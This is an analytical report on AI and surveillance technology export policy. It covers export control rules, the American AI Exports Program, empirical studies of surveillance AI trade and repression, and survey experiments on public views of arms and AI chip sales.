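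The export controls code of conduct isn't binding, so a government that ignores it faces no penalty. WTTL's *Export Controls Code of Conduct Adopted* lists the United States and 23 other countries as supporting it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Israel, a major exporter of spyware, and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, were not on the list.

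The members' most useful promise was to share information. Export Compliance Daily's *US Issues New Export Control Code of Conduct, Export Guidance* (2023) reports that they planned regular meetings to discuss human rights concerns about licence applications and to compare views on new technologies. An official who knows that other suppliers have refused a buyer can judge much better whether refusing too would make a difference. The United States hosted the group's first plenary meeting that September, according to Law360's *What The Export Controls Code Means For Emerging Tech*. The initiative's current status is unclear. Because the code is voluntary, it could lapse without any government formally leaving it.

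### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. According to CyberScoop, the order's aims include spreading American "technologies, standards, and governance models" and securing "continued technological dominance". The department launched the American AI Exports Program that October and has since renamed it the American SI Exports Program. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) says the programme exists to stop countries from turning to America's rival China.

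The department set out its criteria in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (April 2026). It invited consortia of companies to offer packages containing hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The lead company must be American. The Secretary of Commerce designates a package through a "national interest determination", after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. Officials consider whether a proposal complies with the programme's requirements, advances the president's order, protects national security and has adequate cybersecurity. They have no fixed scoring formula and no limit on the number of packages.

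Officials presume that the hardware has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. They can still decline to designate a package that meets this threshold, or designate one that misses it. Separately, a model's owners must normally be at least 51 per cent American. An American company can include a foreign open-weight model if it handles the deployment and support, but not a model from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

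The notice contains no human rights criterion. Officials consider end uses and end users, but as part of national security. Applicants must describe privacy measures, but only alongside the measures that secure their software and AI systems. An official who cared about repression could raise it under either heading, but officials don't have to raise it, or even find out whether the buyer jails journalists. The checks on suppliers are much stricter. Officials must make sure that no company from a country of concern labels the data.

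A practical reason for this gap is that a consortium can apply before it has a customer, so officials may not know who the buyer will be. Under the notice, designation doesn't guarantee an export licence, and every sale must comply with export law. Hardware that needs a licence can therefore still get a human rights review later. But a police force could get a model or application from the government's menu without any such review if the product needs no licence. When a product does need a licence, the Commerce Department reviews the application while also helping to sell the product.

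Applicants also have to identify their foreign competition. They generally have a better case if American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. A likely Chinese sale thus counts in favour of an American one. This resembles the inconsequence argument, except that officials count the lost sale as a harm in itself, so they don't have to show that the Chinese system would do as much harm.

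Designated groups get priority in meetings with foreign governments, in licence reviews and in referrals for federal financing, but they don't get a contract. The International Trade Administration (2026) received 78 applications. On 16 November the department designated 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). These were the first designations, so the department has not necessarily rejected the other 45 applications.

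Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, describes one package, from the business software company Salesforce, as a cloud platform with data management and AI agents that run on Salesforce's own models and those of other companies. Such a package could help a tax office answer letters or a security ministry sort informants' reports, and designating it in advance can't separate the two uses.

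On 30 November, the department opened a second route for groups formed around a particular foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the parts that the deal requires. Since the buyer is known, officials could easily add questions about human rights and about who would benefit. Training for local workers might be the most valuable part of a package for a poor country, but the April notice makes describing it optional.

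Some critics of the programme also judge it by national advantage. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to treat it as economic statecraft rather than use it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Their point also matters under the moral test, because if a rich ministry would have bought the system without help, the financing could have done more good for a country that couldn't afford one.

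### One ministry, two purchases

Suppose the interior ministry of a friendly monarchy under no arms embargo wants software that searches street-camera footage for particular faces. Its police have already used such footage to find and arrest peaceful protesters. A year later, the ministry also wants a general-purpose model that can summarise documents, write code and analyse images. The table shows how the rules would probably apply.

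| Rule | Video-analysis system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU dual-use regulation, Article 5 | Covered if its design suits covert surveillance and someone identifies a repressive purpose | Probably not covered |
| EU arms criteria | Considered if the system needs a licence | Considered if the model needs a licence |
| American human rights review | Applies if the software or its chips need a licence | Applies to any chips that need a licence, but weights have no entry of their own |
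| American exports programme | Eligible as an application | Eligible as a model |

For the video system, a European official first has to decide whether the surveillance is covert. People walking past a street camera can see it, but they don't know that software is matching their faces to a list. Under European Commission guidance from 2024, face recognition for analysing stored video could qualify, depending on its design. If this system does, the official can easily show a clear risk of repression from the police's record and should refuse the export.

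An American supplier might not need to apply for an export licence if its face recognition software runs on ordinary servers. American officials watch exports of fingerprint analysers for human rights reasons, Export Compliance Daily reports, but SIPRI still describes face recognition as a possible addition to the international and European control lists. The police could therefore find it easier to buy face recognition software, which can identify thousands of people from a distance, than a fingerprint analyser.

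The model could eventually do some of the same work, but most of the rules depend on what the supplier designed it for. SIPRI explains that software can be controlled if it is "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, though governments interpret the phrase differently. If the supplier adapts the model to search the ministry's footage, an export official has some evidence of its purpose. If the ministry buys the standard version and adapts it itself, the official may have nothing to review. If the ministry rents the model online, the new American rule on cloud access doesn't apply, because it covers companies from arms-embargoed countries and this ministry isn't in one.

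Officials could close much of the gap by looking at the buyer instead of the product. SIPRI suggests extending military end-use controls to high-risk destinations and users, including buyers who might use AI for systematic and grave violations of human rights. Officials could then stop both sales to this ministry's police. They should probably define the buyer narrowly, because the ministry may also issue passports and run the fire service.

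### How officials apply the tests

The same written test can lead to different decisions. British ministers were supposed to refuse arms export licences if there was a clear risk of serious violations of the laws of war. In 2019 the English Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in licensing arms for Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen, because ministers had not assessed whether earlier Saudi air strikes had broken those laws. The court required them to consider the evidence but left the conclusion to them. They concluded that any violations were isolated incidents and resumed licensing in 2020.

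A government can also find a clear risk and still allow some exports. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 of its roughly 350 arms export licences for Israel because it found such a risk in Gaza. It exempted parts for the F-35 fighter that go into a shared international pool, although some could reach Israel. Ministers argued that withholding the parts would disrupt the whole aircraft programme and damage international security. The High Court rejected a challenge to the exemption in 2025.

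The US Commerce Department authorised about a quarter of the AI chips that companies asked to sell to China between December 2025 and May 2026. That figure doesn't show whether human rights concerns, such as how Chinese police might use the chips, affected any decision. The EU's dual-use regulation requires more detail, including an annual report on applications to export cyber-surveillance items, their destinations and the decisions.

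Even complete figures would be hard to interpret. A low refusal rate could mean that officials approve almost anything, or that companies don't apply when they expect a refusal. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know which buyers companies turned away before applying, and companies rarely publish that.

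## Trade data on who buys surveillance AI and what follows

If much surveillance technology needs no licence, licensing figures can't show who buys it. But companies announce many of their sales, and economists have used the announcements to work out which governments buy and from whom. Other researchers have studied what happens in a country after it imports telecommunications equipment or weapons. An official needs this evidence whether the test is avoiding abuses or strengthening an ally, because both require predicting what a sale will do.

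### Counting the deals

For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues built a database of international sales of facial recognition AI between 2008 and 2021. They started with 1,300 sources cited in a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance. Software extracted the seller, buyer and year from each source, and research assistants checked the results. Only 313 sources described an international sale. The team then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the report, and of 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in a financial database. The final database has 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China was the exporter in 250 of them and the United States in 215.

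The deals in the database vary widely. Huawei sold Laos a "safe city" system, the German company Bosch supplied security equipment for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and Israeli software helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets. The database also includes sales to private companies, since these often work for governments. Each deal is therefore a purchase that could support state surveillance, though many buyers may have had ordinary reasons for it.

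China might sell a lot of surveillance AI because it exports a lot in general. To allow for this, Beraja and colleagues compared the deals with trade in 16 categories of goods associated with other frontier technologies, such as robotics and genomics. Some categories match these technologies only loosely, such as one that covers steam turbines. The data on these goods come from United Nations trade statistics, which have no category for AI. Because the data on AI deals and the UN statistics measure trade differently, the main comparisons use only whether one country sold a type of product to another at all.

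The team classified buyers by Polity score, a widely used rating that runs from −10 for the most autocratic governments to 10 for the most democratic. It counted countries scoring 7 or more as mature democracies and the rest as autocracies or weak democracies. One passage in the paper instead puts weak democracies below 6, which leaves out countries that score exactly 6. The lower group includes both dictatorships and elected governments with serious flaws, so a finding about the group may not hold for a particular country in it.

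### Sellers and buyers

After allowing for the distance between exporter and buyer and the size of their economies, China was about as likely as other exporters to sell a given country a frontier product other than surveillance AI. For surveillance AI, its lead over other exporters was 47.4 percentage points larger. Most of those exporters are minor, however, and China's advantage over the United States alone was 17.2 points.

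The Chinese government's own demand is probably part of the explanation. Chinese police forces buy a lot of facial recognition, and their suppliers get access to street-camera video they can use to train better systems. In earlier work, the same economists found that companies became more likely to export after winning such contracts. Street-camera video is much less useful for training a general-purpose model, so China's lead in facial recognition doesn't imply a similar lead in frontier models. The trade data also end in 2021, before most governments had any reason to buy a frontier model.

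An American official who considers only national advantage could see China's lead as a reason to try to win back the market. Under the moral test, the lead makes the inconsequence argument more plausible for surveillance cameras, because a Chinese company could often supply a buyer that an American company refused. But data on completed sales doesn't show how well the Chinese system would substitute for the American one.

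Mature democracies made an average of 18.2 deals each to buy surveillance AI, compared with 8.5 for other countries. They are richer and buy more of most things. After controlling for GDP and distance, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import other frontier products from a given country. For surveillance AI, the gap was 3.3 percentage points smaller, so it almost disappeared. Autocracies and weak democracies therefore buy an unusually large amount of surveillance AI relative to their other frontier imports, but they don't buy more of it than mature democracies do.

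China's own exports tilt much more strongly. China sold other frontier products about equally to both groups of countries, but for surveillance AI the chance of a sale shifted by 22.2 percentage points towards autocracies and weak democracies. Controlling for Chinese aid barely changed the estimate, so aid doesn't explain the shift. The figure for American exports was −1.5 points, too close to zero to indicate a tilt in either direction.

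Refusals by American companies do not seem to explain China's tilt towards these customers. Of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced bans on certain sales to governments or police, the earliest in 2018. China's tilt already existed in deals made before 2018, when American exports leaned towards mature democracies by 23 points. That lean is absent from the figures for the whole period, so American companies seem to have sold to more autocracies just as a few of them were announcing bans.

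American companies may also keep quiet about sales that would embarrass them. Beraja and colleagues reran their comparisons between China and the rest of the world without the United States and got very similar results, so their conclusions about China don't depend on the American data. Their estimate for American exports could still be wrong. Chinese sales can be secret too. Huawei's contract for a safe city system in Mauritius required the police to invoke confidentiality when civil society groups asked about it. The researchers also know the value of only about 5 per cent of the deals, so they can't compare how much equipment each country sold.

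These findings give officials some reason to ask more questions when the buyer is an autocracy, but less reason to help American companies compete for the same contracts. Replacing a Chinese camera network with an American one is a gain under the national advantage test, but it is a gain under the moral test only if the American system does less harm or its supplier is able and willing to switch it off.

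### Orders in years of unrest

If governments buy surveillance AI to suppress opposition, they should buy more of it when people protest. Beraja and colleagues tested this by comparing each autocracy or weak democracy with itself in other years, while allowing for changes that affected every country at once. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world. Their broad measure covers about 18 million events, including protests, violence, threats and official investigations.

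When unrest in a country rose by one standard deviation, the country was 7.3 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI that year. The figure rose to 9.7 points after further controls for each country's trend, total trade and GDP. Beraja and colleagues found no such rise in mature democracies or in China's exports of other frontier products. Purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern to purchases of surveillance AI, but Chinese investment in construction did not.

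Beraja and colleagues checked whether purchases were already growing before the unrest, in which case something else, such as a long-planned expansion of the police, might explain both the purchases and the unrest. Purchases two years before the unrest did not differ detectably from purchases one year before, which suggests that unrest prompted the orders. But the test covers only a short period, and annual data can't show whether purchases or unrest came first within a year, so in some countries the cameras may have provoked the protests.

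The table gives the main estimates with approximate 95 per cent ranges, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Comparison | Estimate (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| China's extra lead over other exporters in surveillance AI | 47.4 | 41.5 to 53.3 |
| Extra demand for surveillance AI from autocracies and weak democracies | 3.3 | 1.9 to 4.7 |
| Tilt of Chinese surveillance AI exports towards those governments | 22.2 | 2.0 to 42.4 |
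| Tilt of American surveillance AI exports towards them | −1.5 | −16.6 to 13.6 |
| Rise in their imports from China with unrest | 7.3 | −0.7 to 15.3 |
| The same rise, with further controls | 9.7 | 0.3 to 19.1 |

China's lead as an exporter is beyond reasonable doubt, but how far its exports skew towards autocracies is very uncertain, and the link between its exports and unrest is only just distinguishable from chance. The estimate for American exports in years of unrest is larger than the Chinese one but far less precise, so the data don't show that American companies avoid selling to governments facing protests.

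Even so, the timing of an order is useful to a licensing official because it is easy to observe. American officials already apply caution to exports of crime control equipment during civil disorder, and this evidence supports extending that caution to facial recognition. An official who cares only about national advantage might conclude the opposite if the government facing the protests is an ally.

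### What governments do with imported technology

Buying surveillance technology during unrest suggests a motive but doesn't prove that the technology worsened repression. Beraja and colleagues found that elections deteriorated more in autocracies and weak democracies that had imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. The pattern was similar, though less certain, for imports from the United States. When they counted only systems for cities, which are the clearest cases of government surveillance, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. They don't claim that the imports caused the decline. A ruler who has decided to tighten control may buy cameras and harass the opposition as part of the same plan.

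They also report that only one of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 countries that imported less. With so few cases, two more transitions among the heavy importers would have removed most of the difference.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025) comes closer to measuring an effect. It covers 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. Most of the money went to communications equipment, which can carry hospital records or help police read a dissident's messages. For each recipient, the study estimates how repression would have changed without Huawei. It models how repression changed in countries that received no projects, fits the model to at least five years of the recipient's record before its first project, and uses it to predict repression in later years. The estimated effect is the difference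 between predicted and actual repression.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* found that in autocracies, Huawei projects increased digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering, and the targeting of people for what they wrote online. It found none of these effects in democracies. An earlier version, limited to Africa, found that the projects might have slightly reduced human rights abuses in democracies, but that result was less consistent.

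Uganda and Costa Rica illustrate why the buyer's institutions matter. After Ugandan police installed spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, an opposition leader, Huawei engineers who shared their office helped them intercept his encrypted messages and track his location. Costa Rica was the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects. When its president quietly set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data from across the government, prosecutors raided his offices, the legislature held hearings, and he closed the unit.

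The method is especially prone to error with surveillance equipment, because a ruler may order it when a crackdown is already coming. The projection won't include that crackdown, so the study will attribute all of it to Huawei. The finding about unrest makes this plausible. But after accounting for population, income and Chinese aid, the study found that Huawei's projects did not go disproportionately to autocracies or to countries with recent coup attempts. Secret contracts would also tend to make the estimated effect too small, because some comparison countries would have had Huawei equipment too.

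*Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis that used data on protests and Chinese surveillance exports, argues that earlier research substantially overstates how much repression China exports. The Huawei study is the stronger evidence about effects, but it covers only one company's telecommunications equipment, so it can't show that a European supplier's equipment would have been safer in Uganda.

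A democratic buyer isn't always safe either. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined six policing, surveillance and military systems used in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found many of the same features that make abuse easier in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected these features to differ greatly. Examples include police access to data collected for other purposes, and human reviewers who fail to check what the software recommends. Six well-documented systems can't show how common these problems are, but they suggest that an official should ask who can inspect a system and stop its misuse, since the buyer's democracy score is only a rough guide to this.

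Under the moral test, the Huawei study supports treating the same product differently depending on who will control it. The finding matters to the national advantage test only if repression makes Uganda a less useful partner.

### Weapons and civil war

Researchers have studied weapons for much longer than surveillance AI, and have had the same difficulty separating cause from effect. A government may buy weapons because it expects a rebellion, so a civil war that follows the purchase doesn't prove that the weapons caused it. *The build-up of coercive capacities* (Pamp, Rudolph and colleagues, 2018) dealt with this problem using data on 137 countries from 1949 to 2013.

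Pamp and colleagues separated weapons that are useful in a civil war, such as armoured vehicles and artillery, from those that rarely are, such as anti-submarine weapons and satellites. Governments like to keep their forces balanced, so those that buy more of one kind tend to buy more of the other. But a government wouldn't buy anti-submarine weapons because it expected a rebellion. Pamp and colleagues could therefore use purchases of the second kind to predict how many weapons of the first kind a government would buy for reasons unrelated to a coming civil war, and then test whether the predicted purchases made war more likely. A second method, which estimated how weapons affect conflict and how conflict affects weapons purchases at the same time, gave similar results.

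The effect of arms imports on the risk of conflict depended on the country. A high-risk country was one with a recent conflict, an unstable and partly democratic government, and a large group excluded from power. There, going from no arms imports to the highest level in the data raised the yearly chance of a new conflict from 59 to 80 per cent. In a low-risk country, the same increase raised the chance from 0.09 to 0.6 per cent. Pamp and colleagues conclude that weapons can set off a civil war where people already have reasons to fight, but don't create one by themselves. Rebels may attack before the government grows too strong, or the government may decide that it can now win.

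This method would fail if whatever leads a government to buy warships also provokes rebellion. Corruption could do both, although the researchers found that purchases of ships and similar weapons had no separate link to civil war. They also warn that their estimate applies to weapons bought for reasons other than deterring rebels, so weapons bought for that purpose might have a different effect.

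The effect of importing weapons may depend on the kind of weapon. Mehltretter (2022), in *Arming for conflict, arming for peace?*, found that importing small arms did not raise the risk of conflict in the 146 countries studied and may have lowered it, perhaps because small arms help a weak state keep order. Mehrl and Thurner (2020), in *Military Technology and Human Loss in Intrastate Conflict*, found that once a civil war has begun, extra government weapons don't increase deaths if the rebels are weak, because weak rebels avoid open battle.

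An official can use these findings under either test. Pamp and colleagues caution against relying on arms sales to keep a fragile ally stable, which is how governments often defend them. If tanks make a civil war more likely, the sale endangers the ally's people, and the exporter may also lose its ally. The findings are much less informative about AI, because rebels can see new tanks arrive and decide to strike first, but they may not know that the government has bought better software.

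### Whether trade spreads democracy

An exporter might still hope that trade will gradually make an autocracy freer, as American leaders argued when China joined the World Trade Organization. China did not become a democracy, but one country isn't enough to tell whether the argument is right in general. Tabellini and Magistretti (2024) tested it on 116 countries from 1960 to 2015 in *Economic Integration and the Transmission of Democracy*.

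Countries that are becoming more democratic often open up to trade as well, so it is hard to tell which causes which. Tabellini and Magistretti used the spread of air freight to separate the two. Jet aircraft made air transport far cheaper after 1960, while the cost of shipping by sea fell much less. This helped Japan's trade with France, for example, which is much farther by sea than by air, more than its trade with China. Geography therefore gave some countries a larger increase in trade with democracies, regardless of changes in their own politics.

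Tabellini and Magistretti estimate that an 80 per cent rise in trade with democracies over five years raised a country's Polity score by about 4 points, the difference between Malaysia and Canada in 2010. Countries that began as autocracies accounted for the improvement, and trade with other autocracies had no detectable effect. The effect came from imports, not exports, and was stronger when the trading partners were long-established democracies that spent more on public goods. Tabellini and Magistretti think that people who buy good products from successful democracies come to see democracy as more desirable.

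The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Estimates that used ordinary trade figures, without comparing air and sea routes, were roughly a tenth as large. Countries' scores rose by about 1.7 points within ten years of their first big predicted increase in trade with democracies, but that estimate was not statistically significant. The researchers also treat trade in goods as a stand-in for wider contact, including the movement of people and ideas.

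Beraja and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to the belief that trade spreads democracy, but the two studies are compatible because they concern different goods and buyers. Tabellini and Magistretti found the strongest effects for goods such as consumer and cultural products, which ordinary people choose and use. Police buy facial recognition, and the people they watch with it learn little about the merits of the country that made it. There is no evidence that surveillance equipment is harmless when a democracy supplies it.

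For AI, this suggests that the type of export matters as much as the exporter. A chatbot or translation service that people in an autocracy can use freely resembles the goods Tabellini and Magistretti studied much more closely than chips in a ministry's data centre do, although nobody has shown that it has the same effect. Refusing all trade with an autocracy could therefore harm its people by cutting off a possible route to freer government, and the exporter might lose a future democratic ally. An exporter that refused only to equip the autocracy's police would keep most of that trade.

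## Survey experiments on what the public weighs

An official who refuses a profitable sale because of how the buyer treats its people may have to defend the refusal to voters. That will be hard if voters care only about their own country's wealth and security. Asking them directly doesn't reveal much, because they can agree with a principle without giving anything up. In June 2026 the Reagan Institute (2026) found that 81 per cent of Americans thought their country had a moral obligation to stand up for human rights and democracy "whenever possible", but the question didn't mention any trade-offs. Political scientists have therefore designed experiments that make people choose between moral and practical considerations, mostly in decisions about weapons.

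### Choosing between two arms deals

Rudolph, Freitag and Thurner surveyed 6,617 people in Germany and France between October 2020 and January 2021. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare proposals whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw two imaginary arms deals side by side, chose one and rated both, and repeated this with five more pairs. The buyers had no names, so nobody could rely on an existing opinion of a particular country. This invented pair uses features from the experiment:

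| Feature | Deal A | Deal B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's government | Not democratically elected | Democratically elected |
| Human rights | Dissidents persecuted, imprisoned or tortured | Respected |
| Military conflict | Peace | At war, under attack |
| Importance for our security | Important partner | Not an important partner |
| Trade with us | A lot | Little |
| Profit | €1 billion | €10 million |
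| Jobs lost without the sale | 5,000 | 100 |
| Goods | Military surveillance systems | Rifles and pistols |
| Other suppliers | China and Russia | Unknown |

Someone who picks deal B might object to torture or to dictatorship, or might want to help a country under attack, and a single choice doesn't show which. But the experiment contained 79,404 deals, and because their features varied at random, abusive buyers offered large profits about as often as buyers that respected human rights. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of abuse by comparing how often respondents chose each kind of buyer.

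| Feature of the deal | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dissidents persecuted, imprisoned or tortured | Human rights respected | −19.2 |
| Buyer at war as the attacker | Peace | −16.4 |
| Freedom of expression suppressed | Human rights respected | −14.8 |
| Government not elected | Government elected | −10.5 |
| Profit of €1 billion | Profit of €1 million | +7.1 |
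| Important security partner | Not an important partner | +6.0 |
| A lot of trade | Little trade | +3.5 |
| 5,000 jobs at stake | 100 jobs at stake | +1.4 |

Respondents gave the most weight to how the buyer behaves. Added together, the profit, jobs, trade and security partnership in deal A raise its chances by 18 points. The buyer's persecution of dissidents lowers them by 19 points, and its lack of elections lowers them by another 10.5. Adding effects is a rough method, but Rudolph and colleagues found no evidence that higher profits made respondents more tolerant of abuse.

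The effect of 19 points is out of a possible 67, not 100, because in about a third of pairs both buyers would have had the same human rights record. Even if every respondent had always chosen the buyer with the better record and tossed a coin when the records were equal, buyers that respected human rights would have won 83 per cent of the time and the worst abusers 17 per cent. The actual effect is 29 per cent of that maximum. By the same calculation, the effect of an unelected government is 21 per cent of its maximum, that of a security partnership 12 per cent, and that of a billion-euro profit 9 per cent.

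These weights depend on what the deals offered. The greatest strategic benefit in the experiment was helping an "important partner". People who expect AI to decide the balance of power think far more is at stake than that, and respondents might tolerate worse abuses in exchange for a larger gain in their own safety.

### Rival suppliers and just wars

Moral concern weakened, but not by much, if China and Russia were already arming the buyer. The penalty for human rights violations fell by about 14 per cent and the penalty for war by about 22 per cent. The penalty for being undemocratic stayed the same.

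Respondents were 8.4 points more likely to choose a deal if NATO partners also supplied the buyer than if the other suppliers were unknown, and 2.3 points less likely if China and Russia did. Some respondents may have been accepting a version of the inconsequence argument, but it can't fully explain these results, because who the other supplier was would make no difference if all that mattered was whether the buyer could get weapons elsewhere. Respondents may have taken NATO's involvement as a sign that the buyer was acceptable. With China and Russia, they may have been thinking about competition for influence.

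Respondents also penalised a country under attack much less than an aggressor, and hardly at all if it was a democracy that respected human rights. They preferred selling protective gear and military surveillance systems to selling tanks or rifles, perhaps because surveillance harms people less directly.

### People who reject every deal

Respondents also rated each deal from 1 to 7, and the average rating was 3.23. If a rating of 4 or more counts as tentative approval, they rejected most of the deals. To estimate how many people opposed arms exports on principle, Rudolph and colleagues counted those who rated all twelve deals at 3 or below and also rejected a valuable sale to a democracy that respected human rights. About 15 per cent did both. In written explanations, roughly three-quarters of this group objected to arms exports as such.

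The researchers conclude that 10 to 15 per cent of respondents oppose arms exports on principle, or about 7 per cent counting only those who gave every deal the lowest rating. Many of these opponents are probably pacifists, although an isolationist might also reject every sale. A government can't win them over by choosing its customers more carefully. They also care more than other voters about where parties stand on the issue.

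The other respondents wanted both a decent buyer and a benefit for their own country. *How do French and German voters view arms exports?* (Rudolph, Freitag and Thurner) predicts that even very high profits would not persuade people to approve arms sales to Saudi Arabia or Azerbaijan. It expects tentative approval only when the buyer is democratic, preferably at peace, and the sale brings large economic and strategic benefits. This is closest to the view that national advantage should decide which sales to allow, within moral limits. People who considered morality decisive would also have approved sales to a threatened democracy that offered little in return.

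### Differences between countries

French respondents were more willing to sell than Germans, rating 49 per cent of deals below the midpoint compared with 59 per cent in Germany. Germans reacted more strongly to severe human rights abuses and large weapons, and less strongly to profits. Opposition on principle was also more common in Germany, at 14 to 16 per cent compared with 7 to 10 per cent in France.

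After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, German opinion on arming Ukraine changed from about two-thirds against to about two-thirds in favour. The war may have changed Germans' values, or they may have applied the same values to a new situation, since the original experiment had already found more sympathy for countries under attack. Haggerty's *How Attitudes towards Arms Exports Change (through War)* tests these explanations by comparing that experiment with a nearly identical one on about 4,000 French and German people in 2023. The preregistered predictions were that fewer people would oppose arms exports on principle and that morality and security, but not economics, would carry more weight. Haggerty's conference abstract gives no results.

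*Cross-Country Differences in Citizens‘ Reactions to Arms Transfers* (Haggerty, Rudolph and Thurner, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment on about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, surveyed in summer 2023 according to idw, a German science news service. The experiment tested whether Germans worry about arms exports much more than the public in other Western exporting countries does, which people often assume according to *Social acceptance of arms exports* (2023), a project description by its funder, Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung. Moral considerations carried the most weight in all five countries. The countries differed mainly in whether people took security into account, with Germany and Italy on one side and the other three on the other.

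### Arming a government that tortures

*Should we sell arms to human rights violators?* (Efrat and Yair, 2023) reports a simpler experiment. In autumn 2021, 1,824 Israelis read about an unnamed Central Asian government that was fighting rebels and wanted to buy weapons from Israel. Half of the versions added a sentence saying that its security forces tortured people, carried out mass detentions, and kidnapped and killed civilians. Opposition to the sale was 33.2 per cent without that sentence and 54.5 per cent with it.

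Efrat and Yair expected Israelis to be unusually reluctant to judge a buyer in this way, since many are proud of their arms industry and tired of foreign criticism of their country's human rights record. The increase was large, although the sample included too few Arab citizens to represent the whole population.

Some versions also mentioned that the buyer sold oil to Israel or shared its interest in containing Iran. Among people who had read about the abuses, 54 per cent opposed the sale when the text mentioned no ties, 59 per cent when it mentioned oil, and 51 per cent when it mentioned Iran. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. However, only 64 per cent of respondents could later correctly recall what ties the text had described, so the experiment may have underestimated how much such ties matter.

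Other versions replaced the guns with software for hacking rebel leaders' phones to track or strike them. Efrat and Yair expected less opposition to the software, but 55 per cent opposed it, compared with 54 per cent for the guns. This seems to conflict with the French and German preference for surveillance systems over rifles. The wording may explain the difference, since people in the Israeli survey read that the software could help to kill someone.

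In experiments on military aid, Williamson found that Americans strongly preferred aiding democracies that respect human rights, even when they considered a terrorist threat. But the threat made respondents less likely to put democratic values first, especially internationalists, who support military aid the most.

Governments often arm abusive buyers despite such public opposition. In four experiments with citizens and members of parliament in Britain and Germany, Tobias Risse and Christoph Steinert tested whether this is because politicians care less about human rights than voters do. They found no evidence of a difference in how the two groups weighed human rights against benefits, as Peace Research Center Prague's *Experimental research finds no elite-public gap in how human rights are weighed* explains. Both groups tended to oppose sales to abusive governments even when the benefits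 were high, so politicians' attitudes don't explain why governments approve such sales.

### Polls on AI exports

Most Americans say they would restrict chip sales to China, but pollsters have asked almost entirely about national advantage. For the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,000 registered voters in early May 2026. Respondents first read that selling AI chips to China could make American companies the leaders there and give the United States a strategic advantage. They then read the opposing argument, that the United States should keep the largest possible lead and that China would never let an American company control its market. After a further question about older chips, 58 per cent wanted to ban all sales, 33 per cent would sell only less advanced chips, and 9 per cent would sell the most advanced ones. American Compass advocates a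 complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China.

People who favoured restrictions then chose the best reason for them. The most popular reason was that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime. Someone could choose that answer out of concern for Chinese dissidents or fear of the Chinese army, so it is weak evidence of moral concern.

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled 1,023 likely voters on three bills to tighten or oversee exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Between 60 and 66 per cent supported each bill (*Export Control Toplines*, 2026). Asked which goal should take priority for advanced chips, 25 per cent chose "helping American companies sell more technology and compete in global markets" and 64 per cent chose "restricting sales when needed to protect U.S. national security". The words "when needed" make the second option hard to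 reject. AIPI (2026) concluded that voters see advanced chips primarily as a national security concern, but it asked them to weigh security only against sales and innovation.

Wording probably affected the results of other polls too. OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans would stop companies from selling "sensitive, high-tech products" to China. The word "sensitive" suggests that selling them is risky. Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025) describes a poll, sponsored by Verasight itself, that asked whether people approved of restricting "China's access to critical technologies, such as AI". Respondents could answer "neutral", and 43.6 per cent did, while 39.7 per cent approved and 16.7 per cent disapproved. Many people who choose a side in other polls may have no firm opinion.

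None of these polls lets respondents weigh the buyer's treatment of its people against a strategic benefit, and no survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to do so for exports of AI chips, models or surveillance tools. The closest experiments concern other decisions. Fu (2025), in *Chips and democracy*, asked Americans about military intervention and found that whether a country was a democracy affected their support more consistently than its ability to make chips. *U.S. Public Opinion and Government Regulation of Foreign Social Media Apps* (2025) reports a conjoint experiment on banning foreign apps, in which geopolitical concerns mattered most. Those apps could harm the respondents, while the victims of exported surveillance technology mostly live abroad.

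Researchers could easily adapt the arms experiments to AI. A survey might describe a sale of 100,000 chips to a state-owned company and vary the police's record, the risk of diversion to China, the revenue, and whether the supplier could cut the buyer off. It should also vary the benefits to local patients and students, which the arms experiments had no reason to include.

### What public opinion can settle

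Most survey evidence on weapons suggests that the public doesn't accept a pure national advantage test. Under that test, a buyer's use of torture would matter only as a sign of something else, such as being an unreliable partner. Some respondents may have interpreted it that way, but those in the German and French experiment were told separately whether the buyer was an important partner, and Israelis opposed sales to useful abusers about as much as to other abusers. Officials who ignore abuses abroad therefore can't assume that they are doing what their citizens want.

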